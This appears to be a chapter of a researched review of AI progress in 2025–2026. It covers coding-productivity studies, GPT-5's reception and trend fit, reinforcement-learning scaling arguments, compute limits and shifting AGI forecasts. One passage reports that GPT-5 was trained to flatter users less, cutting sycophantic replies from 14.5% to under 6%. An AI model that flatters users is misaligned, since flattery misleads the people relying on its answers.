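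These choices removed many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most, so METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger. METR also had trouble measuring the time spent on tasks, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. It concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

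Some posts nevertheless presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026) corrects this reading in *METR's developer productivity research*. The refusals show that programmers had come to value the tools highly, but not how much time the tools saved, because the developers in the first trial had also wanted to keep using a tool that slowed them down.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and trials in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. It has also tried cheaper methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise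 have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

The respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown among a different group. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group surveyed. Developers in the first trial had overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents made the same error, their threefold speed-up would really be about twofold, but nobody has measured whether the error has changed.

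METR (2026) also estimated how much time Claude Code saved seven staff members in January 2026, using records of their work with it. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13 on the tasks the staff gave it. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true uplift, because people choose to give an agent work that suits it.

### Pull requests at one company

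Studies that use company records avoid having to ask people to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a business-software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

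The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to coworkers whose AI use had not changed, which removes trends that affected everyone. Their main estimate was that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the increase built up with use.

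The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two alternative methods put the average effect at only 14% to 18%, and neither estimate was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods attribute too much of the growth to the general trend.

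The results also fit METR's first trial. AI adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could have been due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern programming languages, so their age may not fully explain the larger increase.

Knowing whether the gains came from better models or from practice would help forecasters. He and his colleagues could not separate the two, because developers were also using AI more as each new model arrived. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases.

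Human reviewers could not keep up with the additional code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. However, the rate of undone changes would not show whether the code was becoming harder to maintain.

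In a review of the research, *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports less reassuring data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. Review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output. The gains that He and colleagues found are, in their view, an upper bound for the industry, because the company they studied did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories.

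### Does more code mean more software?

A pull request is only a step towards usable software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where many programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because a developer from the same period who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately.

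The estimates cover the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that complete a task unsupervised. The effect is smaller on measures closer to finished software.

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output with all three kinds of tool, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
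| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. For a single stage, with equal weight on both, the formula is:

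output = [(C⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2]^(−1/3)

C is the amount of incoming code and H is the available human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, but even unlimited code raises it by only 26% unless human effort also increases or AI takes over some of the human work.

They also found that the number of new apps on four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data leave out software that companies build for their own use, which includes most of the code behind AI research.

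The same bottlenecks matter when using code output to estimate how much AI speeds up research. Kwa (2026), the lead author of METR's time-horizon paper, argues that Anthropic's reported eightfold increase in merged code implies that coding agents have more than doubled its researchers' effective output. Some of his METR colleagues disagree. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. That is doubtful, because 17 times as many lines of code on GitHub came with only 1.3 times as many releases. Even if he is right, AI progress would speed up less than the researchers' output, because experiments also need computing power.

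## What did GPT-5 show about the pace of progress?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, four weeks after METR published its trial of coding tools. GPT-5 was about as capable as a forecaster would have predicted from earlier models, but many users and reviewers were disappointed, and some people moved their AGI forecasts later. Much of the disappointment came from what OpenAI had led people to expect and from a badly run launch.

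### What had OpenAI led people to expect?

GPT-5's name raised expectations. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI had historically increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT. The long wait also raised expectations. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and many had expected its successor as early as that November.

*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* recounts GPT-5's delays. In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the project was stretching OpenAI's computing capacity. In February 2025 Sam Altman offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap, and in April he postponed GPT-5 again and released o3.

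Altman then said that talking to GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high-school student and GPT-4 like a college student, while the finished GPT-5 was like an expert with a doctorate in any topic (Arise News, *Altman unveils GPT-5, calling it pretty much unimaginable in human history*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) called the model "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models".

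OpenAI had also given some warning of GPT-5's limits. After an experimental model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad that summer, the company said GPT-5 was coming soon but it did not plan to release a model with that level of ability "for many months". A commenter on Redwood Research's blog inferred that GPT-5 might be well behind OpenAI's internal models. Altman also told reporters that GPT-5 was not AGI and still could not learn continuously, according to Semafor's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it major upgrade from previous models*.

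### What did users and reviewers object to?

In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was several models under one name. A program called a router sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The router broke for part of launch day, and Altman admitted that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some people therefore formed their first impression of GPT-5 while it was not working properly.

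OpenAI also removed its older models from ChatGPT without notice. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a popular Reddit post by a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days. Complaints like this are poor evidence about capability, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter people less and had acknowledged that such changes can make users less satisfied. In one set of tests, the training cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6%.

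Reviewers had more relevant criticisms. In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, Krietzberg (2025) judged the model more an incremental update than a breakthrough, and quoted a researcher who called it "a disappointment relative to what people were expecting". For *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford looked for testers with a good record in their fields. He reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt saw no noticeable improvement for his work, and that Jesse Richardson, whom Wildeford considers the world's best election forecaster, did not find the model good at forecasting elections.

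These verdicts are evidence that GPT-5 was not a large jump over the models people were already using. Some commentators went much further and drew a conclusion that did not fit the measurements. Wiblin describes a narrative, common among journalists and academics, that GPT-5 was a massive failure and showed AI progress had more or less stopped. This narrative also entered political debate.

### Where did GPT-5 fall on the measured trends?

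The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, which lets analysts compare models across several years. According to Wiblin, the best available score rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and GPT-5 was in the middle of that faster trend. If progress had stalled, GPT-5 would have scored well below it. He cautions that there are few data points from 2022 and 2023, so the acceleration may be less clear than it looks.

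METR's time horizons led to a similar conclusion. On the test suite METR was using at the launch, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 138 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 68 to 281. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the estimate for the same model to 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480, after METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. The 214-minute figure is probably the better estimate, but it was not available in August 2025.

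The two sets of figures also give different impressions of the pace:

| Model | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |

GPT-5 came 16 weeks after o3 and improved on it by a little over half a doubling on the original suite. That implies a doubling time of about 200 days, close to METR's long-run trend. Results on the newer suite imply about 140 days. Two models with such wide intervals can't establish a rate, but neither calculation suggests that progress had stopped. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR said that autonomous capabilities might recently have advanced faster than the long-term trend.

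The table also helps explain the disappointment. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* argues that progress had not stalled, which is right, but also that GPT-5 was not a big step up from GPT-4. That is hard to reconcile with METR's data, in which GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as GPT-4's on the original suite and 61 times as long on the new one. OpenAI had already released much of that improvement in o1 and o3, so anyone who had been using o3 saw only the last step.

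OpenAI also reported gains that time horizons don't measure. With reasoning on, GPT-5's answers were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error, and it outperformed o3 on several kinds of task while using 50–80% fewer tokens. These results come from OpenAI's own tests, but they suggest a cheaper and more reliable product, which is roughly what a company with 700 million weekly users would want.

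### Did GPT-5 show that scaling had stopped working?

OpenAI did not try another hundredfold increase in training compute with GPT-5, so the model could not show that such an increase would fail. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT to use less than its predecessor. If OpenAI had increased compute as it did for earlier GPTs, pretraining would have taken about 10²⁷ calculations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

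Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for its computing power. Before reasoning models, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. The new reasoning techniques let them cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's rough illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now match the result with $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

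OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks this would have required more experiments, training data and time than the company had, when Anthropic's models were already better than OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could.

The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall. Still, OpenAI moved spending away from pretraining, so it presumably expected less from pretraining than before. This is modest evidence of diminishing returns to one method, but Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

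### Ryan Greenblatt's update

Ryan Greenblatt made the most careful public argument for longer timelines at the time, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought progress in 2025 might be unusually fast, especially on programming tasks that a computer can check, because companies were greatly increasing reinforcement learning and might also get very large training runs to work well. He thought this might mean a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, along with near-perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

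GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that, and OpenAI reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Greenblatt calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. This was faster than usual, but he noted that a single jump with o3, followed by a return to the normal pace, would fit the data just as well.

He then projected progress using a doubling time of 170 days. At that rate, it would be about four years before AI could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability, the level at which he thought automation might start to speed up AI research substantially. His estimate follows if GPT-5's 80% horizon was a fifth of its 50% horizon, or about 28 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is about eight and a half doublings longer, which at 170 days each would take just under four years.

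Greenblatt's headline was about AGI before 2029, but his probabilities are for AI that can fully automate AI research and development. For that to happen by the start of 2029, he thought AI would probably have to go through several stages in quick succession. He gave about a 25% chance that it would manage month-long tasks at 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which would require horizons to double every 96 days. After that, fully automating research engineering would probably take more than a year, and his median was about two years. Automating the rest of AI research might take another three months to a year and a half. He expected each gap to be shorter if the earlier stages went quickly, so these estimates can't be added up, but the schedule was still very tight.

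His forecast changed as follows (he gave cumulative probabilities, which are split here into periods):

| When AI can fully automate AI research | His forecast at the start of 2025 | His forecast in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 30% |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% |

He lowered his probability of automation before 2029 and moved half of the difference to the next four years. The later part of his forecast changed less because the evidence pointed both ways. Steady progress in 2025 made it less likely that AI had been about to level off after GPT-4, which supported the case for automation by 2033. But he thought the absence of unusually fast progress slightly outweighed this.

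Some readers thought Greenblatt was reading too much into one release. One commenter suggested that OpenAI had wanted a cheap model that matched its competitors, rather than the most impressive one it could build. Greenblatt replied that his update "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that the launch had only prompted him to write up his views on the whole year. This is a good answer, but he had counted GPT-5 among the training runs "much bigger than GPT-4" that had failed to bring a large jump. If Epoch is right about GPT-5's compute, the model was a weaker test of large runs than he assumed.

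Another objection was that companies had been botching their biggest training runs and would progress quickly once they fixed the problems. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Greenblatt answered that botched runs are unsurprising because companies get only one or a few attempts at each new scale, often on new hardware. If so, the past trend already reflects a good deal of botched training.

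Greenblatt disagreed with Daniel Kokotajlo mainly about whether the length of tasks AI could complete would grow faster than exponentially. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that such growth would halve the average doubling time before AI reached month-long tasks. Greenblatt put the chance at 10% or 15%, because the data so far fitted an ordinary exponential well.

METR's January 2026 revision supports Greenblatt's claim that the most extreme scenario had not happened, but he probably underestimated how fast the trend was. Even on the new suite, GPT-5's time horizon was far below eight hours, which is the very top of its confidence interval. But METR now estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. That is faster than the 96-day pace that Greenblatt had considered unlikely to continue until 2028, although his figure was for 80% reliability and METR's was for 50%.

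### Why can an on-trend result lengthen a forecast?

Normal progress can lead a forecaster to expect AGI later, because a forecast is an average over several possible futures and a normal result makes the fastest of them less likely. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a forecaster considers two hypotheses at the start of 2025: new training methods will bring a breakthrough, or progress will continue at its usual pace.

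| | Breakthrough | Usual pace |
|---|---|---|
| Initial probability | 30% | 70% |
| Chance of seeing an on-trend result by August | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of AGI before 2029 | 60% | 10% |

The forecaster's initial probability of AGI before 2029 is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10%, or 25%. August then brings an on-trend result. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a breakthrough is:

(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 12.5%

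The chance of AGI before 2029 becomes 0.125 × 60% + 0.875 × 10%, or about 16%. It has fallen by more than a third, even though progress has not slowed and the forecaster's estimate under each hypothesis has not changed.

If GPT-5 had instead been above trend, the same calculation would have raised the probability of a breakthrough to 75% and the chance of AGI before 2029 to about 48%. The initial 25% is the average of the forecasts that would follow each result, weighted by how likely that result was. Anyone who would have shortened their timeline after an impressive GPT-5 therefore had to lengthen it at least a little after an ordinary one.

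The same result can also shorten a forecast. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 70% chance that progress continues at the usual pace and a 30% chance that it stalls, and gives AGI before 2029 only a 1% chance if it stalls. If an on-trend result is again three times as likely under the usual pace as under a stall, seeing one raises the sceptic's probability of AGI before 2029 from about 7% to 9%.

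Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, thought GPT-5 changed very little for anyone who had expected the usual pace of progress. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz endorses in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, Miles called the model over-hyped but "basically in line with the projected trend of performance over time". He added that the trend was "pretty nuts" and would radically transform the world if it continued. Greenblatt likewise stressed that on-trend progress was fast. By simple extrapolation, he expected AI to complete half of all self-contained, easily checked month-long tasks within three years.

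## Could the gains of reasoning models be repeated?

GPT-5 kept to the trend, but the trend could still end if whatever was driving it ran out. In the second half of 2025, several analysts argued that part of the jump from reasoning models could not be repeated. Developers had raised thinking time and reinforcement learning from almost nothing, and each further increase would cost far more. If the analysts were right, forecasts that simply extended the recent trend predicted AGI too early.

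### How much came from longer thinking

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made most of the technical case. He asked how much of reasoning models' improvement came from the training and how much from longer chains of reasoning, which add to the cost of every answer.

*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, 2025) separates these effects by comparing Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the model Ord assumed it was built from. Ord plotted their benchmark scores against the number of tokens they used, on a logarithmic scale. The reasoning model's scores lay close to a straight line, and the older model's score was a little below it. That vertical gap is the gain from training when both models write equally long answers. The rest of the improvement came from writing longer answers.

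| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest chains of thought had about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers. Because performance rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens, another equal gain would require multiplying the tokens again. Ord finds that a hundredfold increase typically takes a model from about 20% to 80% on a benchmark.

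The table doesn't cleanly separate the gains from training and thinking time. Reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of a long chain of thought, so much of the gain in the third column could be credited to training too. Two Epoch AI researchers, Anson Ho and Arden Berg, had used the same data to attribute about half the gain to training and half to thinking time. The table also covers only one pair of models from one company. It supports the claim that most of the improvement came with a recurring cost, at least for early reasoning models, but it can't show whether that cost was too high.

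### What an agent costs per hour

In December 2025 Ord examined whether the cost was too high. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of running it on a task divided by the hours a person would need for the same task. If an agent costs $20 to run on a task that would take a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10, however quickly it finishes.

METR had published a chart of how models' time horizons grew with spending on each task. Ord used it to estimate each model's lowest hourly cost, which he compared with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer. The estimates ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. But hourly costs rose steeply as the models approached the longest tasks they could manage. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, or about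 $525 for an attempt that would fail half the time.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. If that continued, METR's trend would show what agents could do if cost hardly mattered, and affordable agents would fall further behind it. In January 2026 Wiblin repeated this argument and concluded that nobody would soon find it worthwhile to increase thinking time another tenfold.

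Ord called his evidence moderate, and the highest figures are the least certain. METR's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates based on o1, and Ord suspected the true costs might be several times lower. The chart also covered only a few models, and METR had run some of them long after they stopped improving.

### One bit per attempt

A developer who can't afford longer thinking could spend more on reinforcement learning instead, and pay only once. The difficulty is that a model gets very little information from each attempt. When the only feedback on a long attempt is "right" or "wrong", the most it can learn from that feedback, in bits, is:

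H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the model's chance of success. If the model succeeds half the time, the result is as unpredictable as a coin toss and carries one bit of information. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the result carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because one more failure reveals little. The result also carries little information when the model nearly always succeeds.

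Pretraining provides information at every token, because the model predicts each token and then sees the correct one. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord's essay for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that this gives at most 16 bits per token early in training, and about 3 once the model can guess most of the text. For reinforcement learning on long tasks, Ord assumes that an attempt takes a million tokens and yields at most one bit. The million-token figure is a guess based on METR's tests, in which o3 could use about 16 million tokens per task, including the tokens it read.

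On these assumptions, pretraining provides about 3 million times as much information per token, which Ord rounds to a million. With shorter attempts of 10,000 tokens, the ratio falls to 30,000. On million-token tasks that the model completes only 1% of the time, it rises to nearly 40 million.

Wiblin said the estimate meant that reinforcement learning might be one-millionth as compute-efficient as pretraining. This overstates the calculation, which compares the most a model *could* learn per unit of compute. A model may learn much less than that from ordinary text. Oxford AIGI also notes that developers could reward partial success, and that some information is more useful than the rest. Knowing whether a program works helps a programmer more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

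Reinforcement learning may have worked so well because each bit of information it provides is so useful. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that models can go from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within a few hundred or thousand training steps. Most of what a model learns in pretraining has little to do with whether it can complete a particular task, whereas the single bit at the end of a reinforcement learning attempt records only whether the model succeeded. As evidence, the essay notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, token by token, provides far more bits but usually works less well.

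This explanation is speculative, but it fits the results better than the bit count alone. It is also consistent with part of Ord's conclusion. A few well-targeted bits can improve a skill the model nearly has, but they can't produce one far from what it already knows. Developers therefore have to supply examples of the desired behaviour earlier in training, so that the model succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

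### How much further could training scale?

Ord also directly estimated the returns to reinforcement learning in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which concludes that a developer typically needs 10,000 times as much of this training to match the benefit of 100 times as much thinking. The main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in thinking raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in training raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

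This was still worthwhile at first because reinforcement learning used little compute. If o1's reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times as much for o3 would still be only 10%. But by July 2025, xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that the company was using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10) / 2, or 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by almost ten.

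Ord roughly estimated that a gain as large as that between successive GPT generations would now require a million times as much reinforcement learning. For Grok 4, this would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size and using five years' worth of the world's electricity. He expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before further scaling became expensive.

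The shortage of information doesn't fully explain these poor returns. A fixed shortage would multiply the compute needed for every gain by the same factor, but wouldn't change how many tenfold increases in compute each gain takes. Longer attempts on harder tasks may explain some of the rest, since they give the model less information per token as training goes on.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is also thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its graphs, which contain only a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study at a much smaller scale, an improved algorithm gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase as a standard one. If OpenAI had found a similar improvement, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to about a hundredfold. Ord's estimate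 therefore reasonably describes how o1 and o3 scaled, but it is a weak basis for predicting what later methods could achieve.

### From checkable problems to messy work

Wiblin says that as 2025 went on, people in the industry saw that practising mathematics wasn't making models good at everything else. Reasoning models were much better at mathematics and code but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. Broad transfer from mathematics to other tasks would have made even expensive training worthwhile. A senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that he now expected AGI later, because such transfer had been one plausible route to very fast progress.

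Ord suspected that the problem was inherent in the method. DeepMind had once hoped that an agent trained on one Atari game would learn others more easily, but training on one game usually made it worse at the next. Pretraining had been different because internet text covers thousands of subjects that developers never thought to test, so a high score on one subject was a sign of improvement in many others. Oxford AIGI predicts that as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, progress on the benchmarks they target will become weaker evidence of improvement in other subjects.

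Controlled experiments have found more transfer than these accounts suggest. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics. Those trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone also improved on other subjects, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often did not.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how far this transfer goes by training copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy practised mathematics problems with checkable answers. Another practised open-ended conversation, and a reward model (a second AI trained to predict which answers people prefer) scored its answers. The table shows the percentage of mathematics and coding problems each copy solved, and how often an AI judge preferred that copy's conversational answers to a reference model's,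 adjusted for length.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Checkable mathematics | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics greatly improved both coding and conversation, but the gain in conversation was less than half of what training on conversation directly achieved. Adding more checkable problems did not seem to help. A model that another team had trained on 46 times as many, from a wide range of subjects, scored only 30.3%. Training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did.

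These results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning produces only narrow skills. They are weaker evidence about agents, because Yin and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion weights and limited each answer to a few pages. Planning a conference, for example, takes weeks of decisions, and the organiser may never learn which were mistakes. In 2026, models still did poorly when researchers had them run a shop or a café. In July Wiblin said outsiders remained "incredibly in the dark" about how much practice on checkable tasks helps with such work.

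Companies can also train directly on the tasks they care about. Wiblin attributes the improved agents of late 2025 to this kind of training rather than to skills that carried over from mathematics. If he is right, weak transfer slows progress towards AGI without stopping it, and the length of the delay depends on how many kinds of work need their own training. This point is close to Patel's objection that a separate training process for every small judgement in a job would not be worthwhile.

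### What happened to the cost argument?

The claim that agents were becoming unaffordable has held up worst. Wiblin reports that a 2026 analysis of METR's tasks, by Anders Cairns Woodruff of Redwood Research, found that the cost of using AI for a task had stayed at around 3% of the cost of hiring a person, or $3.60 for an hour's work by an engineer paid $120 an hour. Models were writing chains of reasoning hundreds or thousands of times longer than a few years earlier, but mainly because they were doing much bigger tasks, which would also take a person longer. The price per token had also fallen.

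Ord had already allowed for bigger tasks by dividing the cost by human hours, so this doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Where costs are measured probably matters more. His most alarming figures came from models at the limit of their ability, where a slightly longer horizon can cost many times as much. The lowest rates in his own data ranged from about 0.3% to 33% of the human rate, which is consistent with Woodruff's 3%.

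*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found similar costs on a different set of tasks. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents built on two AI models cost $0.94 and $2.39, or about 4% and 10% as much. These figures don't show how costs change over time, and the agents' lower cost has little value if their work isn't good enough.

Epoch AI also estimates, very roughly, that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the total cost. If costs fell tenfold each year, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Benchmarks may exaggerate the trend because developers can train small models to do well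 on them without making those models equally reliable on other tasks.

In July 2026 Wiblin partly retracted his earlier argument. He no longer expected the cost of thinking time to be a significant constraint over the next few years, although he noted that Woodruff's result was one analysis of one benchmark. He added that if AI costs 3% as much as a person, a company could let it think about 30 times as long on important work before the two cost the same. That could produce one more jump in performance, but not a lasting increase in the rate of progress.

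The retraction does not affect Ord's split between training and thinking time. Most of the early gains could have come from longer reasoning, which could still be cheap for companies compared with human labour.

Even in January, Wiblin had doubted the larger argument because AI companies had kept making progress by finding a new method each time returns from the last one diminished. They first scaled up pretraining, then the use of human feedback to make models helpful, and then reasoning. In 2026 Anthropic also returned to the older method of building larger models. Its Mythos model was reportedly about five times as large as its previous ones.

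Three or four successes are a good reason not to treat the limits of one method as the limits of AI progress. They don't guarantee another success, particularly since each new method was cheap to scale only because companies had barely used it before. The slowdown that many people expected in 2026 had not appeared by July, when Wiblin reported that Epoch's capabilities index was still rising at its faster post-2024 rate. This is consistent with Ord's forecast of appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards.

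### The limit on chips, power and money

New methods would still need computing power, and the supply can't keep growing at its recent rate. Wiblin argues that the AI industry has grown so quickly partly by taking chips, electricity and technical staff from the rest of the economy. If this continues, AI will use a very large share of all three by 2032, leaving little more to take. He therefore calls 2028 to 2032 a make-or-break period for AGI.

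A hypothetical example shows why growth would slow quite suddenly. Suppose the AI industry buys a tenth of the world's advanced chips and doubles its purchases every year, while total production grows by 20% a year. The industry's share rises to 17%, 28%, 46% and 77% over four years, and in the fifth year it would need more chips than the world makes. From then on, its purchases can grow only as fast as production. If each year's chips are also 40% faster, the growth in computing power falls from a factor of 2.8 a year to about 1.7. A tenfold increase then takes about four and a half years instead of a little over two.

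The real figures show a similar gap. In July 2026 Wiblin said that available AI compute was tripling every year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips was growing by only about 20%. Memory was also becoming scarce, and he expected the slowdown to begin around 2030. Money could run short too, since continued scaling might require spending $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train a single model. Investors would probably pay that much only if AI had already begun to replace human labour on a large scale.

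If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of this period, forecasters should move their dates back by more than the years that have passed. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year through 2032 and a 4% chance in each year after that, because they expect slower progress. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2033, the cumulative chance of it arriving would take 17 more years to reach 50%. It would take less than seven if the yearly chance had stayed at 10%.

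How far the yearly chance of AGI should fall depends on what is holding AGI back. It should fall a long way if AGI mainly requires more computing power, and less if, as Patel thinks, it requires a better way for AI to learn, although researchers also need computing power to test new ideas. AI that speeds up research could also partly make up for slower growth in chips. Wiblin thinks AGI would almost certainly still come, after a slower period in which progress depended mainly on building more chip factories and designing better chips.

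## How far did forecasts move by January 2026, and why?

Between January 2025 and January 2026, three widely followed forecasts of AGI moved later by roughly two to three and a half years. In the table, Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's dates come from the AI Futures Project's history of their forecasts, and the Metaculus dates come from Wiblin. All dates are medians.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Start of 2025 | April 2025 | January 2026 |
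|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027 | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | AGI | 2032 | 2031 | January 2035 |
| Lifland | Full automation of coding | – | 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | July 2031 | – | November 2033 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland now define AGI as AI that can match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of intellectual work. The coding row compares two slightly different milestones. In April 2025 Lifland forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder from *AI 2027*, which had to be much faster and cheaper than a person. His later date is for an "automated coder", which doesn't have to be as efficient. For a company with this AI, giving up AI for coding would be at least as big a loss as giving up its human coders.

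The expected wait grew by less than the forecast dates moved, because a year had passed. Kokotajlo's median was about two and a half years away at the start of 2025 and five years away a year later. Lifland's wait grew from about seven and a half years to nine, and the Metaculus wait from six and a half to just under eight. Wiblin thinks the Metaculus change fairly reflects the mood in the AI industry and is far from cataclysmic.

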